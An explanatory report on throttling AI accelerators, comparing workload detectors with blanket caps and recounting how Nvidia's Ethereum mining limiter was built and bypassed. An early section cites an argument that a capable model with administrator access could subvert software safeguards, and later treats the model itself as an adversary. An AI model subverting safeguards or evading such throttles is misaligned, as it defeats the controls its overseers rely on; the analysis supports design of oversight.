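# Workload detection versus workload-agnostic throttling on AI accelerators

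## What is a throttle on an AI chip, and what could trigger it?

An accelerator is a chip that does many arithmetic operations in parallel. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which was originally designed to draw video game graphics and now does much of the world's artificial-intelligence work. A throttle is a mechanism that keeps the chip running slower than it could, either through its circuits or through the software that controls them. GPUs already have several throttles, mainly to prevent overheating and excessive power draw. A throttle can also target one kind of work. In 2021, Nvidia, the largest maker of GPUs, sold graphics cards that slowed down when they appeared to be mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

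Some researchers now want to be able to slow AI. Copying the mining limiter would require a reliable way to distinguish AI from other workloads. Without one, a throttle has to slow every workload, restrict a part of the chip that AI needs, or make full speed depend on permission.

### Why anyone wants to slow AI

Part of the motive for throttling in hardware is a worry about control. Software safeguards run on the same machine as the model they restrain, and Ma and Forzani (2026) argue in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* that a capable model with wide access to that machine could eventually subvert them. A hardware throttle would be out of the model's reach. Ma and Forzani say the model would then either produce work of the same quality more slowly, which gives people time to investigate, or keep up its pace by falling back on a weaker model, which is less dangerous.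 The argument looks better for long campaigns than for short acts, since a throttle would delay a harmful fifty-line program by only seconds.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre gives an example of two compute limits in *Compute accounting technical details*, an appendix to *Keep the Future Human*, his essay against building superhuman AI. Training a model could use at most 10^27 floating-point operations (FLOP, single additions or multiplications of numbers with a fractional part). Inference, or running the finished model, could use at most 10^20 FLOP per second. The scheme would prohibit any model that exceeded either limit until an international agreement lifted the cap.

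Aguirre defines the inference rate as the computation used to produce the next output, divided by the time between outputs. For a model running steadily, this is roughly the speed of the whole cluster of chips running it. An Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU, performs about 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) per second at 16-bit precision, so the ceiling is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s running one AI system. Under a stricter check, hardware in a tightly connected cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP per second, or about 1,000 H100s, would need regular permission from a remote "governor", which would receive telemetry (the readings that chips report about themselves) and requests for more computation.

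Two details of this proposal matter for chip design. First, the ceiling applies to an AI system rather than to each chip, so an owner could obey any per-chip speed limit and make up the lost speed by adding chips, unless somebody also counts how many work together. Second, the governor's threshold depends on what the cluster could do, regardless of what it is running, so as written, a weather simulation on the same 1,000 chips would need permission too.

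### What a GPU does, and what sets its speed

An ordinary program runs on a computer's central processor, the CPU. ENCCS's *Launching the GPU kernel* explains that the CPU (the "host") controls the workflow and passes the heavy computation to the GPU (the "device") by launching kernels. A kernel is a program for the GPU, such as one that multiplies two matrices. Modal's *What is a CUDA Kernel?* explains that a kernel differs from a normal function because the host launches it once but many threads execute it, mostly at the same time. Nvidia's programming guide adds that programmers divide those threads into independent blocks, which the GPU spreads over its processing units, called multiprocessors. A chip with more multiprocessors finishes the blocks sooner.

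The data a kernel uses starts in the GPU's main memory, which is several gigabytes or tens of gigabytes of DRAM next to the processor. The chip itself has smaller, faster memories, including an L2 cache that all the multiprocessors share. A language model typically needs thousands of kernel launches to generate one answer, and none of those kernels has to be labeled as AI. A matrix multiplication for a chatbot and one for a fluid simulation can be the same kernel with different numbers in it, which is one reason AI workloads are hard to detect.

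Three layers share control of how fast an AI chip runs. The lowest is the silicon, where a clock signal sets the pace and protective circuits can slow it. Nvidia's *NvmlClocksEventReasons* lists the reasons a GPU may lower its clocks. They include a hardware slowdown by a factor of two or more when the chip is too hot, when it draws too much power, or when the power supply triggers an external brake. The list has no entry for the kind of program running, and the one entry that mentions applications refers to clock speeds that somebody has set.

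The layer above the silicon is firmware, low-level software that runs on the device. Recent Nvidia GPUs contain a small management processor, the GPU System Processor (GSP). According to Nvidia's *Chapter 27. GSP Firmware*, it takes over initialisation and management tasks that the driver used to perform on the CPU. The driver is the top layer, and it runs on the host and passes instructions from the operating system to the GPU.

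The boundary between driver and firmware matters because a computer's owner can replace the driver, while the chip's maker can sign the firmware cryptographically so that the device rejects any other version. Nouveau, an open-source driver for Nvidia cards, shows the effect. Although its developers controlled the whole driver, for years they could switch newer cards on but could not raise them above their starting speed. Phoronix's *Nouveau Patches Posted For Running On NVIDIA GSP-RM Firmware* reports that the solution was for Nouveau to use Nvidia's own GSP firmware to change the clocks on RTX 20 and later cards.

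A machine's administrator can slow an Nvidia GPU with nvidia-smi, Nvidia's command-line tool for managing GPUs, but cannot use it to push the chip's power above the maker's maximum. According to Nvidia's manual, anyone with root access (full administrative rights) can lock the clocks or set a power limit, but the power limit must lie between a minimum and a maximum that the device reports.

### Training, prefill and decode

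AI work comes in phases that load the chip differently. Training repeats one step, often hundreds of thousands of times. Each step starts with a forward pass, in which the model processes a batch of text through its layers and predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word), and the program measures the error. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse and computes how a small change in each weight (a number the model learns) would change that error. This takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. In a large run, the chips then have to exchange their results. Finally, the optimizer update adjusts every weight slightly.

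Inference has no backward pass and no weight update. In a language model it has two phases: prefill, which reads the whole prompt in parallel, and decode, which produces the answer one token at a time.

Whether arithmetic or memory holds a phase back depends on how many operations the chip performs for each byte it reads, a ratio that engineers call arithmetic intensity. Take a matrix of N weights, each stored in two bytes. Multiplying it by the data for b tokens takes about 2bN operations, one multiplication and one addition per weight per token. Reading the weights from memory moves 2N bytes. Leaving aside the smaller traffic in the tokens' own data, the intensity is

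2bN / 2N = b operations per byte.

The 40-gigabyte version of Nvidia's A100 can perform about 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second and read about 1.6 trillion bytes per second from main memory, or roughly 200 operations for every byte. Prefill on a prompt of 2,000 tokens has an intensity near 2,000, so the arithmetic units are the bottleneck. Decode for a single user has an intensity of about 1, so the arithmetic units spend nearly all their time waiting for data. In training, arithmetic limits most of the forward and backward passes because they handle thousands of tokens at once, while memory limits the optimizer update because it does only a few operations on each number it reads.

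In Ma and Forzani's simulations of an A100, increasing the L2 cache delay likewise slowed decode sharply but hardly affected prefill, because in prefill the chip has enough arithmetic to do while it waits for data.

These are tendencies, and the people running the model can shift them. A server that decodes for 64 users together reads each weight once for all of them, which raises the intensity of its matrix multiplications to about 64. With a few hundred users, those multiplications can become limited by arithmetic. Workloads that a policy would treat differently can also look alike. Prefill and a training forward pass are both long runs of large matrix multiplications, and their individual kernels can resemble each other more than prefill kernels resemble decode kernels.

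### Four rules for slowing a chip

Any throttle has three parts: a meter that measures something, a rule that turns the measurement into a decision, and an actuator that slows the chip. In a GPU's overheating protection, the meter is a temperature sensor, the rule is a maximum temperature, and the actuator lowers the clock speed. This division adapts one in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which divides licensing schemes into meters, licences and throttling actions.

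O'Gara and colleagues list many quantities that a chip could meter, including running time, energy, multiply-accumulate operations (the basic step of a matrix multiplication) and bytes moved to memory. They match some of these to kinds of work. For instance, heavy traffic between chips suggests training or inference spread over many GPUs, while energy and clock cycles only indicate how busy the hardware is. Many of the counters already exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the H100 tracks operations, memory accesses, power and traffic between chips. It adds that the H100's designers meant these counters for debugging and left them accessible through firmware interfaces, so they are poorly protected against falsification.

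An actuator can slow or shut off either the whole chip or a single function, such as memory transfers. The rule determines whose work is affected, and there are four basic options.

1. Slow the work that a detector recognises. Here the meter feeds a classifier, which infers from power draw, memory traffic or counters what kind of program is running, and the actuator engages only when the classifier reports a target. This is a detector-based limiter. The target could be all AI, or only inference, or only agentic workloads, in which a model works in a loop, calling tools and acting on the results.
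2. Slow all work. A workload-agnostic cap needs no classifier. A permanent ceiling on clock speed or power would be one, and it would slow a film studio's rendering along with a chatbot.
3. Cut a resource that AI needs most. A selective resource limit, such as a smaller usable cache, applies to every program but hurts some far more than others. It identifies nothing, so there is no classifier to fool. Its selectivity is only as good as the difference between AI's appetite for that resource and everyone else's.
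4. Slow all work that lacks permission. The chip runs at full speed while it holds a valid licence, and otherwise slows down or stops. The judgement about what the work is moves from the chip to whoever issues the licence.

Designers can choose the rule that triggers a throttle largely independently of the actuator that slows the chip. Ma and Forzani, for example, say that either a classifier on the chip or a signed command from an outside authority could trigger their cache throttles. Designers could also combine rules, for example by capping all chips and lifting the cap for licensed users.

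### Two ways for a detector to be wrong

Only the first of these rules depends on recognising particular work. A detector's detection rate, or recall, is the share of targeted work that it flags. Its false-positive rate is the share of other work that it flags by mistake.

Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 jobs, 500 of them AI, and a limiter detects 90% of the AI jobs and wrongly flags 2% of the others.

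| | AI jobs | Other jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Slowed | 450 | 190 |
| Left alone | 50 | 9,310 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 |

The limiter slows 640 jobs, and 190 of them, about 30%, are not AI jobs. That share depends heavily on how common AI jobs are. If only 10 of the 10,000 jobs were AI, as might happen on home gaming computers, the same detector would slow 9 of them and about 200 other jobs. Raising the threshold for a flag would reduce the number of non-AI jobs slowed, but the detector would usually miss more AI jobs.

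A single accuracy figure can be misleading. In the data centre above, a detector that never flagged anything would classify 9,500 of 10,000 jobs correctly, for an accuracy of 95%. Ansari cites classifiers that identify AI training with the same accuracy among cooperative cloud users. They may be far better than a detector that flags nothing, but the accuracy figure alone does not establish either of the rates that matter. Ansari found no published study that measures false positives when detecting training from power draw.

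### Who might resist

A detector can also make many more errors when someone tries to evade it than it did in tests on cooperative users. How hard it is to evade depends on which of the layers described earlier that person controls.

A consumer owns one or two cards and administers the computer they sit in. Consumers therefore have full control of the driver and physical access to the chip, but usually little money or laboratory equipment. Because there are many consumers, one skilled person can publish a workaround that the rest can download.

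A cloud tenant, who rents time on someone else's accelerators, normally cannot tamper with the firmware or hardware, and a provider enforcing a limit can take measurements from outside the rented machine. But tenants write their own kernels, so they can shape the signals that a detector measures. O'Gara and colleagues mention two obvious ways to evade detection: adding irrelevant computation to blur the pattern, and splitting a job among several data centres or providers.

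The hardest case is an operator, who owns or runs the machine and controls its software. (A consumer is a small-scale operator, but the operators that matter for AI policy are companies and governments with thousands of chips.) An operator can do everything a tenant can, and can also replace drivers, refuse updates, alter telemetry that passes through the host, and pay specialists to attack the chip physically. O'Gara and colleagues point out that chip security has mostly aimed to protect users from attackers, whereas here the user may be the attacker.

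An adversary's willingness to tamper matters as well as its access to the chip. O'Gara and colleagues borrow a scale that runs from adversaries who spend little and fear discovery, through those who spend heavily but still want to stay hidden, to those who do not care who finds out. Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspections do, and need not make it impossible. That seems reasonable for a company that has a reputation to protect and answers to a regulator. But a government that does not care about discovery could keep running its chips at full speed after inspectors found the tampering.

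Ma and Forzani also treat the AI model itself as a possible adversary. A model that gained an administrator's account would have the operator's control over software but could not physically open the case. Their design assumes that neither a model nor a person can alter the circuits on the chip. This is easy to accept for a model, but it leaves out the most direct attack available to an operator with a laboratory.

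## How did Nvidia's mining limiter work, and how well did it hold?

The closest precedent for slowing only recognised work is the limiter that Nvidia built into the GeForce RTX 3060, a graphics card for gamers, in February 2021. Cryptocurrency miners were buying graphics cards in bulk at the time. *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* (Smith and Cutress, 2021) reports that an RTX 3090, the top card in the range, could earn a miner about $15 a day. Nvidia wanted the RTX 3060 to run at full speed for gamers and at half speed for miners. It helped greatly that Ethereum's ether, the most profitable currency to mine on a GPU, relied on an algorithm that uses a GPU in a very unusual way.

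### What Ethash makes a GPU do

At the time, Ethereum secured its ledger by proof of work. Miners competed to add the next block of transactions, and the winner was the first to find a number, called a nonce, that produced a hash below a set threshold when combined with the block's header. A hash is a fixed-length output that can't be predicted without computing it, so miners had to try one nonce after another. A miner's income therefore depended on its hash rate, the number of tries per second, usually given in megahashes (millions of hashes) per second, or MH/s.

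The algorithm for each try was Ethash. Its designers wanted ordinary GPUs to stay competitive with ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits, chips that do only one job), so they made every try depend on reading a lot of memory. In Ethereum's specification, the miner holds a large table of pseudo-random data, which starts at 2^30 bytes (about a gigabyte) and grows by 2^23 bytes every 30,000 blocks, a period of roughly five days known as an epoch. Leaving aside a small rounding rule, the table's size in epoch e is

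2^30 + e × 2^23 bytes.

In epoch 394, which fell around the time the limiter appeared, this comes to about 4.4 gigabytes. The RTX 3060's L2 cache holds about 3 megabytes, less than a thousandth of that, so nearly every read has to go to main memory. Trying one nonce takes six steps:

1. Hash the block header together with the nonce to get a 64-byte seed, and write the seed twice to make a 128-byte "mix".
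2. Calculate a position in the table from the seed and the current mix.
3. Read the 128 bytes stored at that position.
4. Blend them into the mix, with one multiplication and one exclusive-or (a bit-by-bit comparison) for every four bytes.
5. Go back to step 2, until there have been 64 reads.
6. Compress the mix to 32 bytes, hash it with the seed, and compare the result with the threshold.

Each read position depends on the data from the previous read, so a miner cannot fetch ahead. A GPU keeps busy during these reads by working on many nonces at once. If a read takes half a microsecond, about 1,400 hashes in progress are enough to keep an RTX 3060's memory fully busy. Beyond that point, memory bandwidth is the only limit. *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (2025) and *Ethereum ECCPoW* (2021) also identify memory as the bottleneck, and *Ethereum ECCPoW*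 attributes this to the table being too big for the cache.

This makes the top speed easy to calculate. Each hash moves 64 × 128 = 8,192 bytes, and GPU-Monkey's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 in Crypto-Mining Ethereum Hashrate (MH/s)* lists the card's memory bandwidth as 360 gigabytes per second. So the ceiling is

360,000,000,000 / 8,192 ≈ 43.9 million hashes per second.

The mining pool 2Miners tested the RTX 3060 in March 2021 (*Nvidia RTX 3060 Mines Ethereum without Restrictions. GPU Test Results*, 2021). The card mined Ethereum at 42 MH/s before the limiter acted and at 44 MH/s once it no longer applied. It reached 48 MH/s when the testers ran the memory faster than its rated speed, even though they held the processor's clock at 1,150 MHz, far below normal.

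The same calculation works for other cards of that generation. Smith and Cutress took the reported rates below from Minerstat, a mining-software company.

| Card | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Calculated ceiling (MH/s) | Reported rate (MH/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 Ti | 448 | 55 | 60 |
| RTX 3070 | 448 | 55 | 62 |
| RTX 3080 | 760 | 93 | 98 |
| RTX 3090 | 936 | 114 | 121 |

The reported rates are 6% to 13% above the ceilings, most likely because miners overclocked the memory. The first two rows are the most telling. The RTX 3070 has about a fifth more arithmetic units than the RTX 3060 Ti but the same memory bandwidth, and it mined only about 3% faster. (The method was not new in 2021. eTeknix had earlier reported a mining developer using the same 8 kilobytes per hash to predict the speed of AMD's Vega cards.)

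The limiter could not have identified Ethash by its heavy memory use alone. Ethash's reading loop does about half an operation per byte, close to the figure for a language model decoding for a single user. But decoding reads the model's weights in long sequential runs, while Ethash reads each 128 bytes from an unpredictable place in a multi-gigabyte table.

### What Nvidia disclosed

Nvidia announced the limiter in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) on 18 February 2021, a week before the RTX 3060 went on sale. Wuebbling wrote that the drivers would detect "specific attributes" of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut the hash rate by around 50%. According to ITPro's *Nvidia's RTX 3060 GPU will self-throttle if used for crypto mining*, the limiter affected Ethash, its forerunner Dagger Hashimoto and similar algorithms, but not other kinds of mining.

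Nvidia did not say which attributes the limiter detected. Smith and Cutress supposed that the driver recognised the arithmetic, but they did not know whether it would then lower the clock or withhold part of the hardware. A reader commenting on their article guessed that it looked for Ethash's pattern of memory accesses. This is only a guess, but it fits the algorithm better, since Ethash does little arithmetic and uses memory extremely heavily.

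The delay before the slowdown suggests that the limiter monitored the chip's behaviour for a few seconds before reacting. In the 2Miners test, the card ran at 42 MH/s for a few seconds and then fell to between 24 and 26. Raevenlord, in *NVIDIA's Mining Performance Cap On Unreleased ZOTAC RTX 3060 Shows Results*, described the same pattern in a video made before the launch, where the rate fell from 41.5 MH/s to about 24. A limiter that recognised mining software by its name or code could have acted before the first hash, although Nvidia could also have added a delay on purpose.

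Smith and Cutress thought Ethereum mining would be easy to detect but hard to keep blocked, because miners needed to alter only one driver and could then share it. Nvidia's Bryan Del Rizzo replied on Twitter that the limiter was more than a driver feature. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* quotes him as saying that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware prevented its removal. The card refused drivers without Nvidia's cryptographic signature, so a miner could not simply delete the limiter's code and load the modified driver.

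It is less clear where the detector ran. Raevenlord concluded that the detector was at least partly in the firmware, because the card in the video slowed down without the official release driver. But some driver must have been running, and it may already have contained the limiter. In March, changing the driver was enough to switch off most of the limiter.

At launch the limiter worked as Nvidia had promised. Sandhu (2021), in *Gigabyte GeForce RTX 3060 Gaming OC 12GB*, and Legit Reviews, in *EVGA GeForce RTX 3060 Black Video Card Review*, both measured 22 MH/s, half of the calculated ceiling. Sandhu compared this with 51 MH/s on an RTX 3060 Ti, which overstates the cut because the Ti has about a quarter more memory bandwidth.

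### How long it held

Nvidia did not limit cards it had already sold, as it confirmed in PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'*. It had little choice, since owners could have kept their old drivers. Smith and Cutress saw a similar risk for the new RTX 3060. Laptops with a version of the card had been on sale since January with drivers that had no limiter, so anyone trying to defeat the limiter could study those drivers.

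The first report of a crack was wrong. A photograph from China showed eight RTX 3060s mining at a combined 362 MH/s, or about 45 each, which is roughly what an unlimited card would achieve on Ethash. TweakTown's *No, GeForce RTX 3060 crypto mining hash rate limiter wasn't bypassed* explains that the cards were running Octopus, an algorithm for a different currency, so the limiter had nothing to detect. Other claims appeared in early March, including a Chinese modification that *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* credited with 45 MH/s on Ethereum itself. 2Miners first thought one such claim was fake, then changed its mind when more screenshots appeared, although the Octopus episode had just shown that screenshots are weak evidence.

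In March, Nvidia itself released a test driver, version 470.05, that lacked much of the limiter. The driver went to developers and Windows testers. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, reported on 16 March that it let the RTX 3060 mine at full speed. Nvidia told journalists that it had mistakenly included code meant for internal development, and withdrew the driver, but copies had already spread across the internet.

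The card accepted the driver because the signature was genuine. Neither the detector nor the cryptography had failed. A signature shows who issued software and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the issuer meant to release it. The driver also had no expiry date, and Nvidia had no way to make cards already in use reject it. Smith says such a system is only as strong as its weakest link, which here was Nvidia's own driver team.

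Part of the limiter survived in the test driver, which still checked the width of the card's connection to the rest of the computer. Gaming PCs normally give a graphics card sixteen data lanes, while mining machines often attach many cards by one lane each. The limiter therefore used circumstantial evidence about the machine as well as evidence about the program. The connection check helped limit the damage, as did the driver being for Windows, since most large mining operations ran Linux.

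Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* reports that Nvidia reinstated the limiter in driver 466.27, released at the end of April. Owners already mining on 470.05 had no reason to install it, so Nvidia also needed new cards that could not use the old driver. In May 2021 it released revised versions of the RTX 3060, 3070 and 3080, labelled "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Silently Relaunching RTX 30-series with "Lite Hash Rate" Silicon Edition* collects reports that the silicon had been updated. KitGuru's *Lite Hash Rate RTX 3060 tested, Ethereum mining performance halved* describes an early test in which the revised RTX 3060 was back to half speed. The new RTX 3080 Ti also had the limiter, but not the label. TechPowerUp reported a leaked result of 58 MH/s for it, compared with the ceiling of about 111 MH/s that its memory bandwidth of 912 GB/s would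 allow.

The revised limiter lasted about three months before miners got part of the speed back. In August 2021, a new version of NBMiner, a popular mining program, ran many LHR cards at about 70% of their full rate, and rival programs followed. These programs left Nvidia's signed driver and firmware in place and ran the card in a way that did not set off the limiter. Detection had failed, but only partly, because miners had to give up nearly a third of their speed to stay below the detector's threshold.

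In February 2022 a hacking group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network and stole employees' credentials and confidential files. It then threatened to publish files on Nvidia's hardware unless the company removed the mining limit from its cards. Nvidia did not comply. The material the group published included code-signing certificates, which criminals soon used to make malware look to Windows like Nvidia software. The limiter's unpopularity had given the hackers something to demand, and any limiter that depends on secrets is exposed to this kind of theft, however good its detector is.

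In May 2022, NiceHash, a marketplace for mining power, released software that restored full mining speed on most LHR cards. NiceHash did not publish its method, so it is unclear whether the stolen files had helped, or whether the flaw was in the detection or in the protection around it. The revised limiter had been fully effective for about three months and partly effective for about a year.

Ethereum ended mining soon afterwards, on 15 September 2022, according to *Dagger-Hashimoto*, a page of its developer documentation. It moved to a system in which holders of the currency secure the ledger by putting up deposits. The next month, a routine Nvidia driver update let LHR cards mine at full speed, though by then this was of little use to anyone.

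### What the limiter left alone

Nvidia deliberately gave the limiter a narrow target. TechYes' *Nvidia will not reduce 3060 ti 3070 3080 3090 eth mining* reproduces Nvidia's explanation that Ethereum gave the best return of any currency a GPU could mine, and that other currencies added little to the demand for cards. Nvidia said this could not change quickly, because a currency's value depends on how many people already use it.

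Tests by 2Miners confirm that the limiter did not slow other algorithms. Mining Ravencoin and Zcoin was 1% to 2% slower on the unlocked driver than on an earlier driver with the limiter. If the limiter had been slowing them, mining would have been much faster on the unlocked driver.

The Ravencoin result is a fairly demanding test of the detector because Ravencoin's algorithm closely resembles Ethash. The algorithm is a variant of ProgPoW, which Ethereum's *EIP 1057* proposed as a replacement for Ethash. ProgPoW keeps Ethash's large table and 64 rounds of reading, but doubles the size of each read to 256 bytes, adds reads from a small fast cache, and inserts a random sequence of arithmetic that changes every few minutes. The limiter evidently distinguished the two algorithms. This suggests that Nvidia would have had to rework its detector if Ethereum had adopted ProgPoW, which it never did.

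There is less evidence about ordinary software. Sandhu's general-purpose computing test ran about twice as fast on the RTX 3060 as on the older RTX 2060, so it is unlikely that the limiter was slowing it. Legit Reviews could not run Folding@home, a project in which volunteers' computers simulate proteins, but this was not a false positive because the card had received no work for the limiter to misclassify. A few reviews like these can rule out frequent, obvious mistakes, but they can't establish a false-positive rate across the many different programs that owners run.

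At early 2021 prices, miners could still expect a profit from an RTX 3060 running at half speed. 2Miners estimated that an unlimited card at 48 MH/s earned $4.79 a day before electricity, so a card at 24 MH/s would have earned about $2.40. At the official price of $329, the limiter increased the time needed to recover the cost of the card from about 69 days to about 137.

It is hard to establish whether the limiter made cards cheaper or easier for gamers to find. At launch it covered only one model, and miners could still buy every other card in the range, new or second-hand. They could also buy ASICs, which, according to an estimate in *EIP 1057*, may already have made up as much as 40% of the network's computing power. Smith and Cutress predicted before the launch that the RTX 3060 would be no easier to find than the other cards in the range while mining stayed profitable. The fall in card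 prices in 2022 is not good evidence that the limiter worked, because the price of ether also fell and mining then stopped altogether.

### Why Ethash was an easy target

Detection was the stronger half of Nvidia's scheme, in large part because of how Ethash worked. The algorithm was public and had only one version at any given time. Every other computer on the network checked a miner's result, and a hash with a single wrong bit was worthless, so a miner could reorganise the work or add to it but could not skip any of the 64 reads or make them smaller. Changing the algorithm required the whole Ethereum network to agree.

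Disguise was also expensive. Suppose a miner tries to hide the pattern by adding d bytes of decoy reads to each hash. The hash rate becomes

memory bandwidth / (8,192 + d).

A miner that adds as many decoy memory accesses as real ones runs at half speed, the same speed the limiter would have imposed. If evading the detector required that many decoys, the detector would have limited mining as intended without ever slowing a chip. Adding arithmetic instead would have slowed mining much less, because the arithmetic units were mostly idle, but it would not have changed the memory accesses.

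The card's intended users ran very little that resembled Ethash. Games reuse textures and other data stored close together in memory, so their reads are far less scattered. Some database searches and graph algorithms do jump around large tables, but few people bought a GeForce card to run them day and night. Mining ran continuously, so a detector could take several seconds to identify it and still slow nearly all of a miner's work.

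AI work lacks the most helpful of these conditions. Nobody else has to accept a language model's intermediate results, so its operator can freely change the number format, the batch size or the order of the arithmetic. There are also many models and many ways to run each one, and models can share kernels with other software. A maker copying the mining limiter could reuse the signed drivers and firmware, provided it managed them better than Nvidia did in March 2021, but it could not reuse the detector.

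## What other limits have chip makers placed on particular kinds of work?

More than a decade before Nvidia's mining limiter, makers of graphics cards were slowing certain stress tests to stop them from overheating the cards. Other limits apply to a type of instruction, regardless of which program issues it. The closest case to an AI throttle is the GeForce RTX 5090D, a card for the Chinese market whose AI performance Nvidia cut by 29% to meet American export rules.

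### Stress tests

FurMark, released in 2007, draws a fur-covered ring and loads a graphics card more heavily than any game. Reviewers and owners use it to check cooling and power supply. It caused overheating, corrupted images and driver crashes on some of AMD's Radeon HD 4800 cards.

AMD first limited FurMark through its driver. TechPowerUp's *ATI Deliberately Retards Catalyst for FurMark* (2008) describes how the website Expreview ran FurMark on a Radeon HD 4850 with the new 8.8 driver and got an unusually low score. After Expreview gave furmark.exe a different name, the score rose. This form of workload detection was crude, because anyone could evade it by renaming a file, and the driver would presumably also have slowed a harmless program named furmark.exe.

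A year later AMD improved the detection. Geeks3D's *Catalyst 9.8 and 9.9 Improve Protection Against FurMark* (2009) gives scores for an HD 4850 under several drivers. With older drivers, FurMark scored 2,142 when a setting called Catalyst AI was on and 4,021 when it was off. From version 9.8 it scored about 2,580 either way. The new driver slowed FurMark by 36% instead of 47%, but owners could no longer avoid the slowdown by changing the setting.

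According to Geeks3D's *FurMark Slowdown by Catalyst Graphics Drivers is INtentional!* (2009), AMD acknowledged slowing the FurMark stress test on purpose, saying that such programs damage cards and do not represent real applications. FurMark's developer, who wrote the article and so had an interest in the dispute, replied that FurMark's heat came from drawing a scene in several passes, which many programs do. Another stress test, OCCT, already heated cards just as well, and a future game might too, so a driver that recognised only FurMark would not protect cards from these other programs.

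AMD's next cards, the HD 5000 series, protected themselves more directly by monitoring the temperature of their voltage regulators and lowering the clock when the regulators got too hot, whatever program was running (Smith, 2010, *NVIDIA's GeForce GTX 580*).

Nvidia's GTX 580, released in November 2010, throttled the stress tests FurMark and OCCT. The card had chips that measured its power draw and could have supported a limit on every program. Smith found that other programs with a similar power draw ran at full speed, and concluded that software that recognised FurMark and OCCT triggered the limiter. TechPowerUp also saw the limiter act in those two programs and in none of the games it tried. Sandhu (2010), in *NVIDIA GeForce GTX 580 graphics card review*, got around it by using an older version of FurMark that the driver did not yet recognise. Nvidia planned to add newly discovered stress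 tests through driver updates, according to Geeks3D's *NVIDIA GeForce GTX 580*.

The HEXUS review called Nvidia's choice sensible because people who overclocked the card could still run games beyond its rated power. Smith suspected that Nvidia was also tired of reviewers publishing the extreme power figures that FurMark produced.

### Why makers moved to power limits

A month later, AMD introduced PowerTune, a limit that applied to all programs. Smith (2010) explains AMD's reason in *AMD's Radeon HD 6970 & Radeon HD 6950*. A card must stay within the power and heat that its cooler and the rest of the computer can handle. Without an automatic limit, AMD had to choose a clock speed that was safe even for the most demanding programs, so ordinary games ran more slowly than they needed to. With PowerTune, it could choose a speed that suited games and let the card slow down in the rare cases when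 a program drew too much power. According to bit-tech's *ATI Radeon HD 6970 2GB Review*, this let AMD sell the HD 6970 at 880 MHz instead of 790 MHz.

PowerTune estimates power from how busy each part of the chip is. AMD did not publish its equation, but Smith suggests that it looks something like this:

power = (shader use × shader weight + raster use × raster weight + memory use × memory weight) × clock speed

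Shaders do most of the arithmetic in graphics, and the raster units write finished pixels to memory. The card recalculates its total power a few times a second, using weights from AMD's measurements of how much power each part consumes. If the total exceeds 250 watts, the clock speed drops.

Smith ran 15 programs on an HD 6970, and three of them triggered PowerTune. In FurMark, the card's clock speed fell from 880 MHz to an average of 600 MHz. In the game Metro 2033, it averaged 850 MHz, and the game lost no more than half a frame per second. The third program, a graphics benchmark, also slowed at times. PowerTune therefore slowed FurMark roughly as much as the 2009 driver had, without needing to recognise it, and barely affected the games.

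Nvidia adopted a related system, GPU Boost, in 2012. AnandTech's *GPU Boost* explains that the GTX 680 had a guaranteed speed of 1,006 MHz and ran faster when its power draw and temperature allowed. The gain averaged only 3% in AnandTech's tests, and the card did not yet slow below its guaranteed speed under a heavy load. But its clock speed now depended on measurements of the card, so there was no list of programs to maintain.

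### Limits on a type of instruction

A chip must decode every instruction before carrying it out, so it can slow one type of instruction without guessing what the program is for. But many different programs may use the same instruction.

Chip makers often restrict double-precision arithmetic, which uses 64-bit numbers, on consumer GPUs to keep them out of computing work, according to *All GB/s without FLOPS*, a hardware review by niconiconi, a programmer who writes physics simulations. The restriction helps makers sell different cards for games and scientific computing, because climate models and molecular simulations often need double precision, while games mostly use 32-bit numbers. AI mostly uses 16 bits or fewer. Sometimes the limit is physical. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming et al., 2026) distinguishes GPUs with many 64-bit units from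 those with few, and software cannot add units that a chip lacks. Some simulations can avoid the problem by using 32-bit numbers, which niconiconi says are standard for many of them.

Nvidia restricted much more than double precision on the CMP 170HX, a card it sold to Ethereum miners in 2021 for roughly $4,000 to $5,000. The card used the same silicon as the A100, then Nvidia's best data-centre GPU, and kept nearly all of the A100's memory bandwidth, which mining needs. But Nvidia severely slowed fused multiply-add, an instruction that calculates a × b + c in one step and that most numerical software relies on.

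The table compares niconiconi's measurements with the rates the chip should reach at its normal clock speed, in trillions of operations per second.

| Arithmetic | Expected rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, fused | 12.6 | 0.39 |
| 32-bit, separate multiply and add | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 64-bit, fused | 6.3 | 0.18 |
| 64-bit, separate multiply and add | 3.2 | 0.09 |
| 16-bit | 50.5 | 42 |

A fused multiply-add instruction counts as two operations, so a program that multiplies and adds separately can reach at most half the normal fused rate. The card reached that maximum for 32-bit numbers, but its fused rate was almost exactly one thirty-second of normal (12.63 / 32 = 0.395). A fraction that exact suggests that Nvidia set a fixed ratio for the instruction rather than using a detector that reacted to a program's behaviour. The limit did not slow Ethash mining, which uses integer arithmetic.

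Programmers could recover some of the lost speed by rewriting software without fused instructions. In niconiconi's test, a fluid simulation rewritten this way ran 3.4 times as fast as before, reaching 90% of the speed of a real A100. But niconiconi warns that this is often impractical, because programs depend on ready-made libraries full of fused instructions, and that replacing those instructions also changes how results are rounded. Rewriting did not help double-precision arithmetic, which was about thirty times slower than normal with or without fused instructions.

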